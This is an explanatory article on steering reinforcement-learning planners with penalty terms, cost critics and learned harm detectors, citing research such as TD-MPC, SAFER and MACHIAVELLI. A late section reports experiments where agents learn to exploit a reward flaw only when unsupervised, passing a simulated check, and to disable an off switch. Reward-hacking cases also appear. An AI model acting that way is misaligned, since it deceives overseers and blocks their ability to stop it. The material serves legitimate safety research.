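# Steering a learned planner away from risky plans with penalty terms, and where this fails

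## How a learned planner chooses, and what a penalty term is

A learned planner is the part of an artificial agent that predicts the results of possible plans, scores the plans by those results, and picks the one with the highest score. Its predictions come from neural networks trained on past experience rather than from hand-written rules. Researchers use such planners to control robots and to drive cars in simulation. A penalty term is an amount that the agent's operator subtracts from a plan's score when the predicted results include something the operator considers risky, such as a likely collision. The penalty lowers the plan's ranking, so the planner tends to pick a different one.

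### States, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, or a car's speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. The agent takes an action, such as a set of motor commands. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that measures how well the step went. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects as much total reward as possible.

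Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A discount factor, γ (gamma), usually set a little below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on, given how it normally behaves. The environment doesn't provide this value, so a neural network, called the value function or critic, estimates it. Training adjusts the critic until its estimate for one state matches the reward that followed plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Because the critic learns partly from its own earlier estimates, training doesn't have to wait for distant consequences.

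A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The agent can feed that prediction back into the model with another action to predict the state after that. By repeating this, it can predict the results of a whole sequence of actions before taking any of them. This simulated sequence is called a rollout.

### One planning step

The TD-MPC family of planners combines these pieces. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) introduced the first of them in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*. The name refers to temporal-difference learning, the method for training a critic described above, and model predictive control, an older engineering method that plans a short way ahead, acts, and then plans again. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) ran an improved version on 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings for all of them. *Representation Learning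 Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a successor, Newt, in which one world model takes language descriptions of its tasks and covers hundreds of them.

TD-MPC2 has five learned parts. An encoder compresses the agent's observation into a list of numbers, the latent state. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward network predicts the reward for that step. A critic estimates the value of what comes after, and a policy proposes an action without any search. The latent state only has to support predictions of later latent states, rewards and values, so no part reconstructs the observation.

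At each planning step, the encoder turns the current observation into a latent state. The planner then draws a batch of random action sequences and adds some that the policy suggests. It scores each sequence by rolling it out in the world model, summing the predicted rewards, and adding the critic's estimate for the final state. It keeps the best-scoring sequences, averages them with more weight on the higher scores, and draws a new batch centred on that average. After a few rounds, it executes only the first action of the resulting plan. It then takes a new observation and searches again, starting from the rest of the plan shifted by one step. In *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026), a recent version of this planner, each round draws 512 sequences and keeps 64, and the search takes at least six rounds per action.

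The score of one sequence is

U = Σ γᵗ rₜ + γᴴ V(z_H), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Here H is the horizon, the number of steps in the rollout, and rₜ is the reward the model predicts at step t. The latent state at the end of the rollout is z_H, and V(z_H) is the critic's estimate of the total discounted reward after that point. The powers of γ discount later terms.

The horizon is short. Evers and colleagues use six steps, and the planner they started from used three. Without the last term, the planner would ignore anything that happened later. For a simulated humanoid that has to run, Hansen and colleagues suggest that the rollout can handle accurate joint movement while the value estimate supplies the direction. The formula does not depend on the search method. *Valdi* (Lindenberg and Chitta, 2026) scores plans for a simulated racing car in the same way but uses a different search procedure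 and a different kind of world model.

### Subtracting a penalty

Now let the operator object to something that the best plans keep doing. The penalised score is

U − λP

where U is the score that the planner would otherwise use. P measures the penalised feature in the plan's predicted results: the probability of a collision, say, or the energy the plan would consume. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much reward one unit of that feature costs.

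In an invented example, a delivery robot chooses among three routes, with a horizon of three steps and a discount factor of 0.9. Every route ends in a position that the critic values at 20, so the routes differ only in the rewards along the way and in P, the predicted chance of hitting a person.

| Route | Predicted rewards | U | P | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded corridor | 2, 2, 2 | 20.00 | 0.30 | 18.50 | 14.00 |
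| Side corridor | 2, 1, 1 | 18.29 | 0.15 | 17.54 | 15.29 |
| Loading bay | 1, 1, 1 | 17.29 | 0.02 | 17.19 | 16.89 |

The robot takes the crowded corridor when there is no penalty and when λ = 5, but goes through the loading bay when λ = 20. It switches at about λ = 9.7, which is the crowded corridor's extra reward over the loading bay (2.71) divided by its extra risk (0.28).

Now suppose the parcel is urgent and only the crowded corridor gets it there in time, so the critic assigns a value of 30 to the end of that route. The route's unpenalised score rises to 27.29. The chance of hitting someone is the same as before, but the route now wins even at λ = 20, by 21.29 to 16.89, because its reward is higher.

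### Penalties and hard constraints

A hard constraint would have kept the robot out of the crowded corridor. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines a hard constraint as a function together with a threshold that any solution must respect. If the operator sets the limit on P at 0.2, the planner rejects the crowded corridor however urgent the parcel is. The paper defines a soft constraint as one that a solution can break, but with a penalty for doing so. The penalty in U − λP is softer still, because it has no limit and any amount of P lowers the plan's score.

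A planner can apply a hard constraint during its search. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, extend TD-MPC2 with networks that predict safety costs separately from rewards, including a second critic for future costs. Their planner discards any action sequence whose predicted cost is above the average for the policy's own suggestions, or whose predicted reward is below their average. It ranks the remaining sequences by predicted reward, and if none remain, it uses the policy's suggestions. A high predicted reward does not exempt a sequence from the cost limit, but a wrong cost prediction can let an unsafe sequence through, because the limit applies to the cost the model predicts and not to the cost that later occurs.

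A limit and a penalty also differ in which plans they can select. With the limit at 0.2 and no urgent parcel, the robot takes the side corridor, the best of the routes within the limit. No penalty weight selects that route, because the crowded corridor scores better than it at weights below 9.7 and the loading bay scores better above 9.7. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for an optimisation problem in which every fixed weight gives a solution that either breaks the requirement or overshoots it and performs worse than necessary. Their paper is about training neural networks, but the reasoning applies to any ranking by a weighted sum. A weight sets how much task performance is traded for a given reduction in risk, and so determines the resulting level of risk only indirectly.

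Ramirez and colleagues therefore recommend constraints for requirements that nobody may trade away. They accept penalties for softer preferences. Calian and colleagues give the example of a control system that uses more energy than its operator would like, which is wasteful but not catastrophic. In experiments, *BC-MPPI* (2025) compared a planner that relied on a penalty to avoid obstacles with one that explicitly evaluated the safety of its plans. The penalised planner generally ran faster, but it failed to reach the target in every scenario and had more collisions in scenes with more obstacles, because unsafe rollouts remained among those it used to build its plans. This result covers one penalty in one set of scenes, and other penalised planners have done much better.

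### Why operators use penalties anyway

Penalty terms are appealing largely because they are convenient. The search in a TD-MPC planner needs only a number for each rollout, and any method of computing that number will work. *CoRL-MPPI* (2025) lists this flexibility among the main advantages of the search method, since engineers can write objectives and constraints of any form directly into the score. The alternative is to change the reward and retrain, which takes new computation and often new experience, and may alter behaviour unrelated to the risk.

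*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of this form to a planner that drives a simulated car. P is the predicted probability that a collision has happened by a given moment, averaged over a 1.6-second rollout, so an early collision gets a larger penalty than a late one. The paper sets λ to 50. At that weight, the penalty for a collision predicted with certainty from the first step is about as large as the whole discounted return of a good plan.

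Qu and colleagues explain why the extra term is useful even though the reward in this system already punished collisions. In the ordinary score, a crash affects the reward of a single imagined step, the discount shrinks that effect, and its size depends on how well the reward network extrapolates to a rare event. A separate detector has the simpler task of indicating, with a number between 0 and 1, whether a collision has happened yet, and the operator chooses how much weight that number gets.

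They then drove the same 76 routes three times with λ = 0 and three times with λ = 50, using the same trained networks. With λ = 50, collisions with pedestrians fell by more than a third, from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km. The share of routes that the car completed without any collision rose from 38% to 50%, so half of the routes still had a collision or went unfinished. The car completed slightly more of each route than with λ = 0, so it did not avoid collisions by standing still. Collisions with other vehicles fell from 31.7 to 28.3 per 100 km, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

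The operator can also choose which events to penalize. The same detector predicts red-light and stop-sign violations, and a set of multipliers determines which of these events count toward the score. In the driving test, Qu and colleagues counted only collisions.

But the penalty is easy to apply only once the detector exists. To train theirs, Qu and colleagues used 22 million recorded steps of simulated driving, including more than 30,000 collisions, most of which they staged with deliberately poor drivers. Detection is also harder with a TD-MPC world model, because Hansen and colleagues designed its latent state to drop whatever does not help predict reward. A detector may therefore find no trace in the rollout of a feature that has no bearing on reward. Qu and colleagues dealt with this by letting the detector's training reshape the latent states. An operator can change the penalty's weight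 between one decision and the next, but a new kind of risk may well require more training.

### What the operator has to decide

An operator who adds a penalty must decide where to apply it. Qu and colleagues apply theirs when the planner chooses a plan, whereas Calian and colleagues subtract λ times a cost from the reward during training. A third option is to lower the value estimates themselves. The operator must also decide what P measures, because the planner will avoid the measured feature, not the harm the operator had in mind.

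The operator also has to choose the weight λ. If λ is too small, the robot stays in the crowded corridor. *SIT-LMPC* (2026) warns that arbitrarily large constants can make safety dominate performance, so it recalculates the weights during operation. Finally, the operator has to judge how far to trust the estimates of U and P. Evers and colleagues point out that a planner searching for the highest score can exploit errors in its own networks, settling on a sequence whose estimated return is higher than anything the environment will deliver. If the estimate of U is too high by more than λP, the penalized plan scores higher than it would with an accurate estimate of U and no penalty.

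## Adding the penalty to the reward, to the value estimate or at the moment of choice

An agent may behave differently depending on in which of these three places the operator adds the penalty, even if the penalised feature and the weight are the same. A small invented example shows why.

An agent makes two moves. It first goes left or right, which earns no reward. On the left it can take either a step worth 10 that the operator has flagged as harmful or a safe step worth 2. On the right it can take only a safe step worth 7. The discount factor is 0.9, the flagged step has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0, and λ = 9.

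With no penalty, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the agent goes left and takes the flagged step. The operator would prefer it to go right, since 7 is the most it can earn without doing harm.

| Where the penalty enters | Score of left | Score of right | What the agent does | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9 | 6.3 | Left, then the flagged step | 10 |
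| In the reward, with values relearned | 1.8 | 6.3 | Right | 7 |
| On the flagged step only, at the moment of choice | 9 | 6.3 | Left, then the safe step | 2 |
| Through a separate estimate of future cost | 0.9 | 6.3 | Right | 7 |

### In the reward

If the operator puts the penalty in the reward, the flagged step is worth 10 − 9 = 1, and the agent has to relearn its values. It does so with the Bellman equation:

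Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The best action on the left is now the safe step, so the value of going left falls to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the agent goes right.

The penalty has changed a move that the operator never flagged. In a longer task, repeated updates carry the penalty back one step at a time, so the agent can start avoiding a harmful step long before reaching it.

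*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) adds the penalty to the reward, training a single critic on r − λc, where c is the cost of the step and λ is the penalty weight. A single critic is simple, but it stores only the combined value, so a low value could mean a safe future with little reward or a harmful one with high reward. Changing λ also requires learning the values again.

*SafeDojo* (2026) identifies another drawback in a method for training robots that scores each attempt at a task relative to a group of other attempts. If the operator combines reward and cost before the method normalises them, their relative sizes are lost. *SafeDojo* normalises reward and cost separately within the group, then subtracts the cost from the reward.

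### At the moment of choice

Suppose the operator leaves the reward and the learned values alone, and subtracts 9 only when the agent is about to take the flagged step. Neither first move is flagged, so going left keeps its old value of 9, which includes the 10 from the flagged step, and the agent goes left. There the flagged step scores 1 after the penalty and the safe step scores 2. The agent takes the safe step and earns 2, when it could have earned 7 by going right.

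A larger weight doesn't help, because the agent goes left at every λ. It then takes the flagged step if λ is below 8 and the safe one if λ is above 8. With the penalty in the reward, or with a separate estimate of future cost, the agent goes right as soon as λ exceeds 3.

The result is worse if the left side has no safe step. Suppose its only two steps are both flagged and worth 10 and 6. The penalty lowers both by 9, so their order stays the same and the agent takes the one worth 10. A filter that blocked flagged steps would leave the agent with no step to take.

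A planner that simulates future steps avoids this problem within the length of its rollouts. With two-step rollouts and the penalty on every predicted step, going left scores 0.9 with the flagged step and 1.8 with the safe step, while going right scores 6.3. But if the flagged step comes after the rollout ends, only the critic's estimate for the rollout's final state can reflect it, and a critic trained without the penalty will count that step as a gain of 10. In the planner of Evers and colleagues, which plans six steps ahead, a penalty on the rollout alone would miss any harm from the seventh step on.

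### In a separate cost critic

A cost critic estimates future costs in the way that an ordinary critic estimates future rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the quantity it estimates as

V_C(s) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ], starting from state s and following the policy π,

where cₜ is the cost at step t and E is the average over possible futures. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q_R − λQ_C, where Q_R is the ordinary action value and Q_C is the matching estimate of cost. In the example, the agent's existing policy is to go left and take the flagged step, so Q_C for going left is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going left scores 9 − 9 × 0.9 = 0.9, and the agent goes right. It hasn't relearned its reward values, and the operator can try a different λ without retraining either critic.

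In a planner with rollouts, the cost critic takes over where the rollout stops. The penalty P becomes

P = Σ γᵗ cₜ + γᴴ V_C(z_H), with t running from 0 to H − 1,

which has the same structure as the formula for U. *SafeDreamer* (2023) scores every imagined trajectory with learned reward and cost models and a critic for each. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) also uses cost critics at the end of imagined trajectories, to detect dangers that lie further ahead.

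Some cost critics estimate a probability instead of a sum. In *MESA* (2021), the critic learns the discounted probability that the agent will ever break a safety constraint. Its training target is 1 if the agent breaks a constraint now, and otherwise the discount factor times the expected estimate for the next step. An operator can use such a critic to compute a penalty or to filter out dangerous actions. This filter can act earlier than one that only recognises the flagged step, so in the example it could block the move to the left.

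### Whose future costs the critic estimates

Going left scores 0.9 with the cost critic but 1.8 when the agent relearns its values from a penalised reward. Both scores are correct, but for different behaviour after going left. The 0.9 is the penalised value of going left and then taking the flagged step, as the agent has done so far. The 1.8 is the value of going left and then taking the safe step, which is the agent's best option there under the penalty.

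*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that if a reward is a weighted sum of components, its value under a given policy is the same weighted sum of the components' values under that policy. So Q_R − λQ_C equals the value of the penalised reward, provided that both critics evaluate the same policy with the same discount factor. It isn't necessarily the value of the best policy under the penalty.

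The difference doesn't change the agent's choice in the example, because 6.3 is higher than both numbers. But suppose the step on the right were worth only 1.5, so that going right scored 1.35. The agent would go right, although going left and taking the safe step is worth 1.8. Further training would correct this, because once the policy takes the safe step on the left, the critics learn a reward value of 1.8 and a cost of 0 for going left.

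Critics trained on different policies can cause a more dangerous error. Suppose the cost critic learned from a cautious agent that always took the safe step. It estimates a cost of 0 for going left, so the combined score is 9 − 0 = 9, which includes the reward of the flagged step but none of its cost. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in robots. Developers train a safety critic on data from a policy whose only objective is safety, and which may, for instance, never grasp the bag the robot is supposed to move. In use, the critic has to evaluate actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which are rare in its training data.

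The dependence on policy also affects how researchers can train a cost critic. Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, updates each estimate using the best action in the next state. *Safety Modulation* (2025) points out that this doesn't work for costs, because they are by-products of actions that the agent chose for their reward. On the left side of the example, the highest available cost is 1 and the lowest is 0, and which one counts depends on the step the agent will take. Latyshev and colleagues therefore update both their reward and cost critics using the next action their policy would choose.

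They treat errors in the two critics differently, though. For reward, they take the lower of two estimates because learned values tend to be too high, while for cost, they average five estimates. *Approximate Shielding* takes the lower of two estimates for cost as well, to avoid overestimating it. But a low cost estimate is the optimistic one, and an agent that relies on it may take dangerous actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that if the cost critic is inaccurate, methods that adjust λ to keep within a cost budget may meet the budget only on average.

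### Separate values in a driving planner

Separating the two values can also make them easier to learn. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), Cai and Hsu describe a planner for a simulated car in dense, unregulated traffic. The planner searches a tree of possible futures, and a neural network estimates the value of what happens after the tree ends.

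The reward for a collision at speed v, in metres per second, is −1000 × (v² + 0.5), which is −36,500 at the car's top speed of 6 metres per second. The reward is −4 for each time step spent standing still, −4 for a lane change and −0.1 for braking. So the total value changes little in ordinary driving but drops steeply close to a possible collision, which makes it hard for one network output to fit.

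Cai and Hsu split the value into two parts that add up to the total, one for speed and smoothness and one for collisions. For each part, the network predicts whether the value is zero and, if not, how large it is. At each point in the tree, the search chooses the action with the highest total value and passes both parts of that action's value back to the previous point, so both parts describe the same future behaviour. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same principle to any number of reward components. Each component has its own value estimate, but all are evaluated under the one policy that acts on their sum.

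In new crowds on the map used for training, one version of the planner had near-misses in 0.57% of time steps, compared with 1.00% for the same kind of search without learned networks. It also drove more slowly, at 2.74 metres per second rather than 3.53, which may partly explain the lower rate. Cai and Hsu didn't test the planner without the split, so these figures don't show how much the split contributed.

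A second version of their system learned its policy directly from reward. For this version, they replaced the collision penalty because collisions were too rare and the penalty too large. The new penalty was 1/(9t²), where t is the estimated time to collision in seconds, which rises smoothly from about 0.01 at three seconds to 1 at a third of a second. A penalty in the reward can influence earlier decisions, as in the two-branch example, but only if the agent encounters it often enough to learn from it.

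### Additions to the reward that change nothing

Developers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning when the real reward comes late. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal, collecting reward without ever reaching it.

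In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of addition that can't cause this problem. (*Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.) The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. For each step from state s to state s′, the designer then adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

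The proof, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, presents it, adds up the discounted additions along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

Σ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to 0. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this is true however the environment responds to the agent's actions.

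Suppose the operator tries to keep the agent away from the left side by giving that state a potential of −9 and every other state a potential of 0. Moving left now earns 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1, but any step out of the left state earns an extra 9, so the flagged step is worth 19 and the safe step 11. The value of going left is −8.1 + 0.9 × 19 = 9, the same as without the penalty, because the discounted bonus for leaving the state cancels the penalty for entering it.

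A penalty meant to change the agent's behaviour must therefore not be potential-based. Subtracting λ for the flagged step avoids this problem, because no later step adds it back. But an operator could use the potential-based form by accident, for example by penalising a car when the predicted danger rises and rewarding it when the danger falls, with a discount on the new level. This is potential-based shaping with Φ equal to −λ times the danger. A car passing close to a pedestrian would then lose reward as it approached and regain it as it drove away. Penalising the level of danger at each step, instead of changes in it, would avoid giving the reward back.

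Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, among additions that depend only on the step taken, this form is the only one that preserves the optimal policy in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward. Any other penalty can change the best behaviour in some environment, though not necessarily the one the operator cares about.

A similar result applies to changing the value estimates just once. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping a learner's rewards with Φ has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to its initial action values. If an operator lowers the starting values for both steps on the left by 9 and leaves the reward alone, training will undo the penalty and return the values to 10 and 2, as long as the agent still goes left now and then. Bahrpeyma notes that the equivalence is established only for agents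 that store values in a table and choose actions based on the differences between values. It doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks.

### Confusing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show what can happen when a designer uses value in place of reward. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent has to pass through the instrumental goal to reach the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability, ε.

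With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends most of its time in the common state but averages a true reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 = 5 because it is a useful place to be. Under the designer's reward, an agent that stays there collects 5 on every step, while one that keeps moving averages only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays at the instrumental goal, where its true average reward is −1, the worst possible in this environment.

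Marklund and colleagues show that even a small mistake can produce the same worst outcome. They consider reward functions equivalent to (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is the optimal value and β measures the degree of confusion. For any minimum β fixed in advance, however small, this happens when M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof covers only this three-state example, though they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can seldom revisit high-reward states but can easily linger in states with high value and below-average reward.

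Reward functions learned from human choices can contain this confusion by accident. People comparing two short clips of behaviour may well prefer the one that ends in a promising position. If the learning method assumes they judged only the rewards within the clips, it counts the value of that position as reward. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent must use a ladder to reach a key. With a reward function learned from people, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

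An operator could make the same mistake with a penalty. Suppose a car can pass a hazard slowly, in ten steps with a 2% chance of a collision at the end, or quickly, in two steps with an 8% chance. If the operator subtracts λ times the cost critic's estimate from the reward at every step, the total penalty, ignoring discounting, is 10 × 0.02λ = 0.2λ for the slow pass and 2 × 0.08λ = 0.16λ for the fast pass. This favours the fast pass, which is four times as dangerous, because the operator penalises the same possible collision at every step. If the operator instead subtracts λ times the estimate once, when the car chooses between the two, the penalty is 0.02λ for the slow pass and 0.08λ for the fast one.

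A designer can use value in the reward without this error by adding the potential-based shaping term with Φ equal to the estimated value. An agent that stays where it is then receives (γ − 1)Φ from this term, which is zero or slightly negative for a state with positive value, so the agent would no longer be rewarded for standing on the top rung of the ladder.

### When the agent learns while something overrides it

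Operators can combine penalties during training with filters at deployment. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues add a safety term to the agent's value estimates during training, and a shield then removes actions it predicts to be unsafe. The safety term ranges from −1 to 0 and is multiplied by a weight α, so it can't outweigh a difference in reward value larger than α. The term is zero for policies that never incur a safety cost, so it doesn't affect which of them is best. Kwon and colleagues add the shield because training alone can't ensure safety when friction or other physical conditions change.

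If the agent keeps learning while a filter is active, the filter can also affect what it learns, because the environment may receive a different action from the one the agent picked. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse this situation using a modified-action Markov decision process. This adds to the usual states, actions and rewards a rule that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. The rule can represent a safety filter, a human supervisor or a damaged motor.

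In the two-branch example, suppose the agent's critic still gives the flagged step the highest value, and a filter replaces that step with the safe one. Q-learning updates the value of going left using the next action the critic values most. That is still the flagged step, so the value stays at 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent keeps going left and getting 2. Sarsa, another standard method, can use the action the agent actually took. The value of going left then falls to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the agent learns to go right.

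Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the behaviour that would be best if nothing ever overrode the agent's actions, assuming that the agent stores values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. They also describe two versions of Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually executed, while virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy and ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Methods that try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, such as evolution strategies, take overrides fully into account.

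In the two-branch example, taking overrides into account is clearly better. But an agent that does so may also learn to escape supervision. Langlois and Everitt tested this with an agent that chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either setting, it can do the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either setting. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

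Each method produced the same policy in all 100 training runs:

- Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching them.
- Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there.
- Evolution strategies chose reality, behaved honestly in simulation, and exploited the flaw in the real task, which the supervisor then allowed.

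The last policy earned the most reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

The same division appeared in two grid worlds. In one, a supervisor can stop the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. None of the four methods behaved well in both worlds.

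These results bear on planners like that of Latyshev and colleagues, whose critics resemble virtual Sarsa in that they learn from the next action their policy would take, not the one the planner carries out. If an operator put a penalty only in such a planner's search, the critics' training targets wouldn't include it, and the critics could keep assigning a high value to states whose best options the search will reject. This is likely but not established, because the proofs of Langlois and Everitt cover only values stored in tables.

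Developers can partly control which overrides an agent learns to anticipate by choosing which action to record in the training data. If they record the action the agent selected, Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment. In the two-branch example, the flagged step would then appear to earn 2, and the agent would learn to go right. If they record the action that was executed, Q-learning ignores the override. Langlois and Everitt note that recording the selected action would teach a Q-learning agent to avoid the whisky, while recording the executed action would still give it no reason to disable the off switch. Choosing what to record works only when the override depends on what the agent would do in its current state. It can't represent a supervisor who, as in the simulation test, examines how the agent would behave somewhere else.

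## Penalising listed harms with a learned detector

In the two-branch example, the operator already knew which step was harmful. A real agent meets too many situations to flag by hand, so the operator needs a program that recognises harm in situations nobody has labelled. The most direct way to get one is to list the harms that matter, have people label examples of each, and train a neural network classifier on those examples. The classifier takes an action, often with a description of the situation, and outputs a score for how likely the action is to be harmful, which the operator uses to lower the action's value.

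Much of the evidence comes from text games, where the state is a passage of prose and the actions are short sentences. The agents mostly choose one action at a time from learned values and don't simulate the future. A planner could apply the same classifier to each step of a rollout and add up the results to get P.

### The artificial conscience

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, called this kind of detector an artificial conscience. Their rule is

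Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if f(a) > τ, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise.

Here f(a) is the classifier's score for action a, and τ (tau) is a threshold. At each move, the agent computes the ordinary value Q of every available action. The classifier scores the same actions, and the agent subtracts λ from the value of each one that scores above τ. The agent then chooses using the adjusted values.

In an invented example with λ = 10, a player wants to get past a guard.

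| Action | Q | f | Q′ at τ = 0.5 | Q′ at τ = 0.6 | Q − λf, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the guard | 8.0 | 0.92 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Bribe the guard | 6.5 | 0.55 | −3.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Wait | 5.0 | 0.04 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The agent waits when the threshold is 0.5 and offers a bribe when it is 0.6. At the 0.5 threshold, it would attack if it could not wait, because both remaining actions are flagged.

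To test the rule, Hendrycks and colleagues used 25 adventure games that Infocom published in the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every place where the player could do something morally significant. They graded each harmful act from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. The games' own scoring was a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert players' walkthroughs were labelled immoral.

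These labels served only to measure the result. The classifier was a language model trained on a separate collection of everyday moral judgements. Its input was the action alone, written as a sentence beginning with "I", so it had no information about the scene. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 10, large enough for the penalty to work almost as a ban.

With the penalty, the total severity of harmful acts per episode fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) About half of the drop came from two games, and harm rose in three. Progress through the games barely changed, at 3.64% of the available points with the penalty and 3.68% without it. But these agents played so poorly that the result is weak evidence of how many points a competent player would have to give up.

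When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the classifier with the true labels, severity fell to 0.13 and progress was still 3.52%. Most of the harm that remained under the classifier therefore came from its mistakes, not from the rule. The classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried putting the penalty in the reward, by subtracting 0.5 for each immoral action. With the true labels, this left a severity of 1.26, about ten times the severity with the penalty on action values. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the penalty is applied, because the penalty was 0.5 in the reward and 10 on action values. They point out that a penalty in the reward can take an action's consequences into account, whereas their classifier has to judge the action in advance.

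### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

In 2023, Pan, Chan and colleagues applied the idea to a much larger set of games, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, and at each decision the player picks an action from a list. The labels cover 13 types of ethical violation, including deception, killing, stealing, spying and unfair treatment. They also record how much power the player gains and how often the player's actions make other characters worse off. An agent's violation count is the number of scenes per playthrough in which it commits a violation. Researchers usually scale the count so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

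Pan and colleagues trained an agent with an artificial conscience that predicted immorality, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking, and penalised each with its own weight and threshold. They applied these penalties to the action values during training, so the agent gathered its experience with the penalties in place.

### Steering an agent after training

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested whether an operator could apply the detectors to an agent after training, without changing how it was trained. They call this test-time policy shaping. They chose ten of the benchmark's 30 test games that together covered the ten most common types of violation well. For each game, they trained an agent for 50,000 steps only to earn points.

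Separately, they trained a classifier for each type of violation on scenes from games not used for testing. Average accuracy was 88.8%, and average recall, the share of harmful actions that a classifier flags, was 89.6%. Both averages include the classifiers for power and for harm to well-being.

Their method doesn't subtract a penalty. It mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attr(a)

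P_RL(a) is the probability that the trained agent would pick action a. It comes from a softmax, which raises e to the power of each action's value and divides by the total, so higher-valued actions get higher probabilities. P_attr(a) comes from a softmax over the classifier's negated scores, so the action the classifier scores as least harmful gets the highest probability. The weight α runs from 0, where only the agent's probabilities count, to 1, where only the classifier's do.

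Mixing at α = 0.5 restrains the agent much less than a large penalty would. Suppose the trained agent gives a killing action probability 0.9 and the classifier gives it a probability close to 0. The mixed agent still kills about 45% of the time. Subtracting 10 from the action's value before the softmax would reduce the probability to less than one in two thousand.

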